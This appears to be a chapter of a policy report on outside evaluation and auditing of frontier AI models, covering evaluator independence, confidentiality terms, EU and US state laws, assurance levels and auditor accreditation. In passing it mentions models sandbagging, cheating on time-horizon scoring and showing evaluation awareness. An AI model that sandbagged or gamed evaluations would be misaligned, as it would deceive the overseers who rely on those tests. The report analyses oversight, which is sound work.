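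A press officer or a hurried adviser could turn the same results into this:

> Independent experts have tested Alder 4 and have moderate confidence that the risk is low. Even with its safeguards off, the model failed 80% of simulated attacks. Testers spent 90 hours trying to defeat its safeguards and failed. There is no evidence that it could attack a well-defended organisation.

The second version is easier to read and its numbers are all correct, but it is misleading. A model that fails 80% of the time has about an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. There is no evidence about well-defended organisations because nobody tested one. The evaluators had moderate confidence that the model was dangerous to small companies, and they never called the risk low. The minister also can't tell from this version that a decision is due by Thursday.

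A briefer could just as easily turn the same figures into an alarming line, such as "New AI hacks one company in five for $2,000." That line leaves out that the company was simulated, the attacker started inside the network, and the safeguards were off. It also presents 4 out of 20 as a precise rate, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%.

The comparison with the public model also needs care. If the two models were equally good and succeeded four times between them, all four successes would be Alder 4's about 5% of the time. That is decent evidence that Alder 4 is stronger, but a minister who plans to tell Parliament this should ask for more attempts first.

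Before sending a briefing, its author can give it to a colleague who knows nothing about the test and ask how likely harm is, how good the evidence is and what the minister has to decide. If the colleague's answers differ from the evaluators', the author should rewrite the briefing.

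## Payment, confidentiality and the right to publish

A minister who reads a briefing like the one on Alder 4 should also ask who paid the evaluators, and whether the developer could have stopped them from reporting worse findings. Most outside evaluators depend in some way on the companies whose models they test. A company may pay their fees, supply free computing credits, decide whether they get to test the next model, offer their staff jobs, or control what they publish.

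### Fees, credits and investors

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline the offer. METR accepts no payment for its assessments and also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include AISI, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office.

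METR accepts free credits from AI companies and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. OpenAI counts these credits as a form of compensation. If a company withdrew its credits, METR would have to find the money elsewhere or do less work. "No payment" is accurate if it means cash, but the companies do give METR something of value.

Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay. It generally asks for the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

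Two months later Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first, though the other two directors could outvote that one (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo's published rules also don't cover product sales, so a developer could in principle buy Apollo's monitoring software while Apollo was evaluating its models.

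Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models, has ties to two competing developers. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named it as one of four outside groups that would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The work may be useful to OpenAI, but it is a weak basis for telling the public that OpenAI's models are safe.

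Government institutes don't need fees from developers, but they still need access, which developers mostly give voluntarily. They also answer to politicians, and the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. Some institutes fund other evaluators too. AISI has hired Apollo to develop tests for deception and has donated to METR, so a government that wants a second opinion on AISI's work may end up asking an evaluator that AISI has paid.

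### OpenAI's right to approve METR's report

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol begins with a note on independence. METR had signed a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. In a footnote, METR explains that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, not judge METR's safety conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review, and made no other changes that it considered problematic.

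OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR's conclusion about Sol's abilities relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared privately. If those scores had been alarming, OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion based on them. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public can rely on.

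The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 define confidential information broadly, including unreleased models and their outputs, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement. One excerpt requires written approval before any publication. Another lets researchers publish noncommercial work without approval if it concerns a model's generally released version. Under that second excerpt, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, but trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets.

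If companies can block reports, the public can get a false picture even when every published report is honest. Suppose 20 of 100 evaluations find a serious problem, and companies block 10 of those 20 reports. The public then sees 90 reports, and 10 of them (about 11%) describe a serious problem, although the real rate is 20%. If evaluators could at least announce each time a company blocked a report, readers would know that ten were missing.

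METR had described the same review and approval in its November 2025 note on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In its 2023 pilot, it had no right to report its findings outside the companies. Terms improved in late 2026, mainly because evaluators gained the right to describe the restrictions placed on them. METR had this right in its November study of Anthropic.

OpenAI agreed to similar rights that month for two groups that will work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the nonprofit research lab's six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six of its staff.

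| Engagement | What the company controls | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and OpenAI, June 2026 | Approval of the text, with a legal right to block conclusions that depend on non-public information | METR published a description of the terms |
| METR and Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
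| Transluce and OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information, and no published results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Apollo Research and OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions limit the conclusions and readers' ability to check them |

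Apollo accepted one unusual restriction on publishing what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff. Either OpenAI must formally confirm the information or Apollo must establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks by people who don't know the whole story. It also lets the company keep an accurate but embarrassing remark out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined, so it can tell readers that something is missing.

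### AEF-1 and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Evaluators wrote the standard for their own use. METR contributed to it, and Transluce hosted the forum's public launch. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators can attach to their reports.

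Under AEF-1, the company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator. It must state whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the company or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these rules leave large gaps. The employment question covers only current jobs, so an evaluator who left the company last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer "no". By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous four years. AEF-1 also doesn't bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator, so Anthropic could control a group that tests OpenAI as long as the group disclosed Anthropic's stake.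 American heart associations treat a tie to a competing drug maker as a relevant conflict and bar panel members with such a tie from voting on the recommendations it affects.

Some of these gaps have mattered in practice. One evaluator in METR's study of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR still answered "no" to the checklist question. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR was more open than the checklist required. METR was less open in its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention that one contributor had left OpenAI for METR the year before.

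Former employees often know where to look, so a ban on hiring them would make evaluations worse. A better rule would require evaluators to disclose recent jobs and bar anyone negotiating for a job with a company from working on its evaluation. METR says it pays base salaries competitive with the top AI laboratories, which should make job offers from companies less tempting.

In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of the forum's members also share funders and board members, and that much of their money comes from effective altruism. AEF-1 doesn't require them to disclose their donors' investments in AI companies. It should, though any bias could run either way. A donor with shares in a developer may prefer reassuring results, while one who gives because AI seems dangerous may prefer alarming ones.

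### Transluce's pilot against the standard

Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, which makes the pilot a good test of AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum also published stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside companies, in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories.

| Condition | From | Terms of the pilot | Met? |
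|---|---|---|---|
| The company has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | AEF-1 | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace, and approves the staff | Mostly |
| No evaluation staff also work for the company or a direct competitor | AEF-1 | OpenAI can screen staff for conflicts; Transluce has not named them | Not yet clear |
| The evaluator can speak directly to the company's board | Letter | A board committee gets the full report and hears complaints | Yes |
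| Redactions are limited in time and protect only critical interests | Letter | OpenAI can request redaction of any non-public information | No |
| The public can see the findings | Letter | Only those about released models | Partly |
| Access matches that of senior staff doing similar work | Letter | OpenAI decides each request, and Transluce says the access isn't "employee-level" | No |
| The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings | Letter | Not mentioned in the published terms | Not yet clear |

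The pilot handles payment well, but publication and access much less well. Its most serious shortcoming is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, one of which was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will be able to use at least one internal-only model, but if it finds something alarming, the findings will go to the board committee and not to the public.

Three of Transluce's leaders signed the letter in a personal capacity eight weeks before Transluce announced terms that fall short of it. They may have reasonably decided that a limited pilot was better than none, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027. But this also illustrates how little bargaining power evaluators have, since even people who have just publicly stated their minimum conditions may accept less when the alternative is no access.

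### What voluntary access buys

Besides blocked reports, critics of voluntary access worry that an evaluator who hopes to test the next model may soften a sentence or leave out a suspicion without being asked. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 can't address this because its checklist covers the current evaluation, not what the evaluator hopes to get later. METR gave these critics some support when it disclosed that worry about discouraging future invitations affected its drafting decisions in the Hugging Face investigation.

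Evaluators reply that only the developers have the evidence. METR can test openly available models without their developers' help, but in 2025 only its private questions to Anthropic revealed that the company had underestimated the training pressure on its model's chain of thought. METR also describes its Sol evaluation as a way to try out methods before a formal oversight relationship adds friction.

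Access hasn't stopped evaluators from criticizing companies, either. METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, then continued to work with the company. On 4 December, less than three weeks after Apollo announced its pilot, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo said it might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. It could say this because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work.

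These cases make complete capture unlikely, but they can't rule out milder restraint, because readers can't see what evaluators decide to leave out. Voluntary access is worth having for the facts it produces. If an evaluator with voluntary access reports a problem, readers can take it very seriously, since the evaluator had reasons to play it down. They should give less weight to the same evaluator's reassurances, especially those that depend on a judgement call.

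### Pooled funding and assignment

Credit ratings provide unusually direct evidence that who pays for a judgement can affect it. Rating agencies once charged investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

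Apollo's and OpenAI's rules against fees that depend on results are sensible, but an evaluator paid a fixed fee still has a reason to please a client who can hire someone else next time.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. Pooling the money would stop any one company from cutting off an evaluator that displeased it. But the Forum represents the developers, who might all prefer lenient evaluators, so someone independent would have to decide who gets the money.

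The best evidence for pooled payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a new system, which assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.

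The effect is large and comes from a randomised experiment, but the researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much the pool or the random assignment achieved alone. The repeat measurements may have been essential. They are harder to copy in AI because repeating a test can't settle whether a model was sandbagging, whereas an inspector can simply measure a chimney's smoke again. A second evaluator could still rerun a sample of tests or read the same transcripts, and auditors who expect a check would probably take more care.

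Random assignment would also need more evaluators, because it would make little difference if only one or two groups could assess a company's monitoring of its agents. Politics can be an obstacle too. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law called for a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission did not adopt the system.

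### Rotation, guaranteed access and legal protection

Rotating evaluators can keep them and the companies they assess from becoming too comfortable with each other. Italy has required listed companies to change their audit firm periodically since 1975. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. A learning period that long would be a serious problem in AI, where a model may be out of date within months. American law instead requires the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years but lets the firm stay. Similarly, the person who leads an AI company's assessments could change more often than the organisation that runs them.

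A legal guarantee of access would address evaluators' fear of not being invited back, which pooled money and rotation cannot. Financial audit offers some indirect evidence that inspectors' access matters. American inspectors can examine the work of foreign audit firms in some countries but not in others. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that firms open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries may differ in other ways, and the study concerns inspections of auditors rather than auditors' access to companies. A guarantee would also have to cover information and staff, because otherwise a company could comply by giving evaluators access to the model while refusing to answer their questions.

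If researchers who have no agreement with a developer try to defeat its model's safeguards, the company can suspend their accounts or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes legal and technical protection for good-faith testing. The US Justice Department set a precedent in computer security in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the main federal hacking law, though companies can still sue them. In an earlier US government survey, 60% of security researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from reporting a flaw to a vendor. This is evidence that the fear is real, but not that legal protection works. A safe harbour wouldn't give anyone access to unreleased models, so it would mostly help people who test public products, by letting them publish without asking the developer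 first.

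## Audit requirements and standards in law and industry

As of December 2026, a developer can legally release a frontier model in the United States without letting any outsider test it. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors sooner. The European Union has gone further on testing individual models, but developers there still choose their evaluators and can sometimes release a model without one.

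### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which they can choose to meet by signing the Code of Practice. The code, published by the European Commission (2025), requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate each model for systemic risks, in addition to doing their own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and good information security, and they must promise to protect commercial secrets. They must also be free of "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. It is unclear from this definition whether an ordinary fee counts as financial dependence.

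Under one of the two exemptions, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it can't find any, provided it started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The think tank interface had recommended almost the same rule, with a four-week search, because few qualified evaluators existed and a guaranteed market would encourage more to start up.

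The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier model on light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The earlier model must have reached the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have been through the full risk assessment. This condition stops a developer from comparing each new model with the last exempt one, which could let its models become much more dangerous in small steps.

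The exemption relies on benchmarks, which can't show that the new model is more capable if both models score close to the maximum. The Code calls for a safety margin to cover measurement error, but each developer decides whether its own model qualifies and has an incentive to find that it does.

The Commission's AI Office receives the developer's report on each model and can ask for a detailed description of the evaluations. Developers publish a public summary only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

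Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Its access therefore doesn't depend on a developer's willingness to grant it. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws require identical safety frameworks and release reports. Both address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction,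 committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Neither law requires outside testing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The developer must also report, with each new model, how much outside evaluators were involved, but it could apparently comply by reporting that none were.

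New York can, however, fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework, by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that promises outside testing in its framework therefore has to carry it out. But the fines also give companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

California and New York both considered going further than their final laws. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's expert working group recommended third-party audits. New York's original act required a yearly compliance audit and publication of a redacted report, and it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version dropped both the audit requirement and the ban.

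### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois has adopted the audit requirement that New York dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the requirement as the first of its kind in an American state. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer. A company qualifies if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

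Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accountancy firm could probably qualify by subcontracting the technical work.

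Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company may require them to read the material on its premises and forbid them from taking notes or making copies. The law doesn't mention access to the model itself. An auditor who wanted to repeat one of the company's tests would have to argue that such access was necessary.

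The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. It must also describe the method, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

It isn't clear whether the state can see the full report. The agency and the attorney general can request access, but only "subject to the redactions permitted" by the law. Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to have some. If the state sees only what the public sees, it can't easily check whether the redactions are justified.

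The audit's biggest limitation is that it mostly checks a company against its own framework. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once a model can do cyber tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and its newest model can do 30-hour tasks. An auditor can confirm that the company kept its promise without assessing whether 40 hours was a sensible threshold.

The same section of the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Since the audit covers the whole section, the auditor arguably has to check those statements too, which could make the audit much more demanding. To judge whether "the risk is low" is misleading, an auditor would have to examine the evidence for it, much as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports. But an auditor could instead read the provision narrowly and check only that somebody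 senior had approved the statement.

The EU and state rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Outside evaluation | Who chooses the evaluator | Access owed | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required for each model from a signatory, with two exemptions | The developer | "Adequate" access, information and time; 20 business days suits most tests | The AI Office sees the developer's report; the public may get a summary |
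| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Not required; large developers must disclose how far they used it | The developer | None | The public, in a summary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | The company; the state and the public get a redacted copy |

The state laws also share a gap because they define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. A developer that builds an equally capable model with less may fall outside them, however dangerous the model is.

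### Federal testing and the September Accord

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government early access to advanced models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order sets a 30-day access period before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, and extends access to some operators of critical infrastructure. Thirty days is slightly longer than the Code's 20 business days, but the operators presumably want some of that time to fix the weaknesses a model finds, which leaves less time to find them.

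The order also set a 1 August deadline for a framework for voluntary reviews. Officials finished it on time and briefed companies on it, but the White House did not publish it. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, people expected the framework to resemble the testing already under way. Companies that weren't at the briefing would have to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms. On 9 September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Trump to release the framework.

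The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model for them. That reason doesn't apply to who does the testing, how long they get or what happens when a model does badly. Unless the government publishes these terms, nobody outside the process can tell whether it kept to them.

At the end of September, six companies signed a separate White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The commitments are voluntary, though the White House was considering making them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

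The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

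The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will presumably check. Each company's standards will be internal documents, so six auditors could check compliance with six different sets of standards. No auditor has to finish by a set date, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with one.

The pilots that Transluce and Apollo Research are running at OpenAI would be hard to count as audits of the company, because they examine particular questions about OpenAI's models and evaluations rather than whether the company as a whole has met a standard.

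The Accord probably won't replace the Illinois audit either. Illinois will let companies comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if it requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own. The Accord is a voluntary promise, so it doesn't require audits. If the federal government made it binding, companies would have a good reason to ask for audit terms just strict enough to qualify.

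### The four AI Assurance Levels

The word "auditor" in the Accord could mean anyone from a consultant with a checklist to a team that reads the company's training records. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which distinguish audits by how much confidence they can justify. AALs are easy to confuse with the Access Levels that Charnock and colleagues devised for the EU Code, which describe only what an evaluator can see and how much time they have.

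At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.

AAL-2 requires auditors to have more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. They also examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally, protects them from theft and makes decisions about safety. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach this level soon.

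AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. Auditors at these levels would take still fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine the full range of its relevant systems and processes. At AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Rival governments would probably want something close to AAL-4 before relying on each other's audits. Reaching it would be very difficult because auditors would have to establish that the company had no undisclosed model or training run, which they couldn't do by reading documents the company had selected.

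Auditors need more evidence at higher levels. It can include the model's internals, the training process, records of governance and computing use, and interviews with staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could analyse it and give the auditors only the results. The second method is attractive but calls for caution, because GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the Hugging Face transcripts was sometimes partial.

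Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover catastrophic misuse, harm from a model's own mistakes, the security of users' data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would choose their own measures rather than just confirming the company's. Boards and executives would see the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

The proposal's most useful idea for lawmakers is to time audits according to how quickly their conclusions go out of date. An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so each report would list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them stopped being true. Slow-changing matters such as governance would get periodic reviews, a new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest. Of these, Illinois requires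 only the periodic review. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow almost sixfold between yearly audits.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol belongs at AAL-1. METR had good access to the model but relied on benchmark scores and questionnaire answers from OpenAI. To reach AAL-2, METR would have needed to check those scores against the original runs, question staff who hadn't prepared the answers, and see for itself how OpenAI was using and monitoring the model internally.

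METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn came closer to AAL-2 because it used staff interviews and internal data, but it covered only one question, how much AI progress had sped up. An audit that examined security, monitoring and release decisions in the same depth would be a fair example of AAL-2.

The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to carry out such audits. That is a reason to be careful with their view of how much auditing is needed. The scale is still useful because it makes it harder for a company to present a light review as a deep one.

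### Is the science ready?

Many people who value outside scrutiny still think it is too early to require it by law. Their best argument is that nobody can yet measure what an auditor would have to certify. METR's estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. If a law had set a limit of 100 hours, the auditor's choice of scoring rule would have determined whether OpenAI could release the model.

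Governments have made some progress on common methods. In 2024 their institutes formed a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first joint exercise, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model, showed that small differences in method could change the results. The British and American institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can agree on one set of tests. But agreement on general principles doesn't help an auditor much, because an auditor needs to know what token budget to use, how to score a run in which the model cheats and how many failures are enough.

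Evaluation awareness is a strong objection to laws that make a model's release depend on a score, but a much weaker one to audits of what companies do. Without solving that problem, an auditor can still establish whether a company ran the tests its framework requires, whether anyone was watching the monitors at the weekend and whether the published report matches the internal one. METR did not need a benchmark in 2025 to bring to light Anthropic's mistake about its own training.

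Waiting for better measurement before requiring audits could also slow its development, because evaluators learn which methods fail by using them on real models with real access, and voluntary arrangements have given them rather little of that. A sensible law would require the audit now and leave the choice of tests to a standard that experts can update. Illinois comes close by referring to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist yet for frontier AI, so the first auditors may largely set their own in 2028.

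### Too few auditors, and what they would cost

The size of the auditor shortage can be roughly estimated. In its study of Anthropic, METR needed about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to answer one difficult question. Illinois lists ten topics that a company's framework must cover. If each took as much work as METR's question, an audit would require about six people working for a year, and the six companies in the Accord would need about 36 people in total.

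That is a lot of people for a field in which METR and a few others do most of the deep work, and many of those with suitable skills already work for the developers. Recruiting and training that many by 2028 is possible, especially as ordinary audit and security firms already understand some of the ten topics, such as cybersecurity and internal governance. The deadline of 31 December 2026 is far less realistic if the companies want auditors who can do more than read policies.

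A legal duty to undergo audits would also help create a supply of auditors, because firms are more likely to train specialists if they know that every large developer will need an audit each year. But the market could fill with firms that are good at producing reports and know little about AI, so there must be some check on auditors' quality as their number grows.

Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these laws cover. If each auditor cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, six would cost $2.4 million, which is less than 0.5% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois covers. Computing could add a good deal, since METR used about $400,000 in credits just to read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The demand on senior engineers' time may be a more serious burden. It would be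 heaviest for a small developer, which is a good reason to keep the revenue threshold.

The penalties look weak by comparison. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, so on these figures it would be cheaper to skip the first audit than to pay for it. Fines for later violations can reach $3 million, only slightly more than the cost of compliance. Bad publicity would probably matter more to a large company than the fine.

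### Box-ticking and security

Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, list the risk of a "checkbox exercise" first among the problems to solve. The easiest report for an auditor who hopes to be hired again is one confirming that a long list of policies exists. A clean report of that kind could do harm, because ministers and customers might worry less about a company that an auditor had "approved", even though the auditor had checked only that the company kept its own promises.

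Requiring auditors to state their assurance level would reduce this danger, because an AAL-1 label would show readers that the auditor had mostly relied on the company. Auditors should also have to test a sample of the company's claims. For example, an auditor could randomly pick 50 of the previous year's alerts from the company's monitors and trace how staff responded to each. A year of good responses is harder to fabricate than a good written policy on responding to alerts.

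Concerns about security are harder to dismiss, because an auditor who works for several developers would hold secrets from all of them and would be an obvious target for spies. METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that even a careful evaluator makes mistakes. Developers might also reasonably object that broad access for outsiders goes well beyond what most developers give today.

To protect sensitive material, Illinois lets companies insist on on-site review and restrict notes and copies. These protections are sensible for model weights or a recipe for faster training. But if a company applied them to everything, the auditors would have to write a detailed report from memory, and nobody could later check their work. The restrictions should depend on how sensitive the material is, and the auditor's report should describe any that hindered the audit. Illinois requires auditors to describe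 the nature of the information they reviewed, and they could report the restrictions there.

### Who should accredit the auditors?

Accreditation is the usual way to address concerns about quality, but none of the state laws provides for it. In Illinois, a company decides whether its auditor is competent, though the attorney general can object. Developers also appoint their own evaluators under the EU Code, but the Code gives some indicators of expertise for the people who run evaluations, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field.

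interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators for competence, independence and integrity. It argues that developers would share more with evaluators they could trust. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties, so that a group good at testing biological risks wouldn't have to be good at everything. Above it they would put an "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit whose standards needed government approval, with the power to withdraw accreditation. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction.

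The inspections may matter more than the certificates. A certificate shows that an auditor was competent when it applied for certification. An inspector who reopens last year's audit can find out whether the auditor missed something, so auditors who expect inspections have a reason to be thorough even when their clients would prefer that they weren't. The Gujarat pollution experiment is the best evidence that such checks can work, although it tested them together with other changes.

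Most of the people now qualified to run an accreditation scheme come from organisations that would apply for accreditation, and they could set requirements that only their own methods meet. Requiring degrees and years of experience would also exclude some of the best people in the field, because it is only a few years old.

A practical exam would be fairer. An accreditor could give candidates a model with a hidden flaw, or a company file containing a few planted errors, and see what they found. The searching team did poorly in AISI's auditing game on sandbagging, which is a reason not to set the pass mark too high. If skilled evaluators failed the exam, legislators would still learn which claims no auditor should certify yet.
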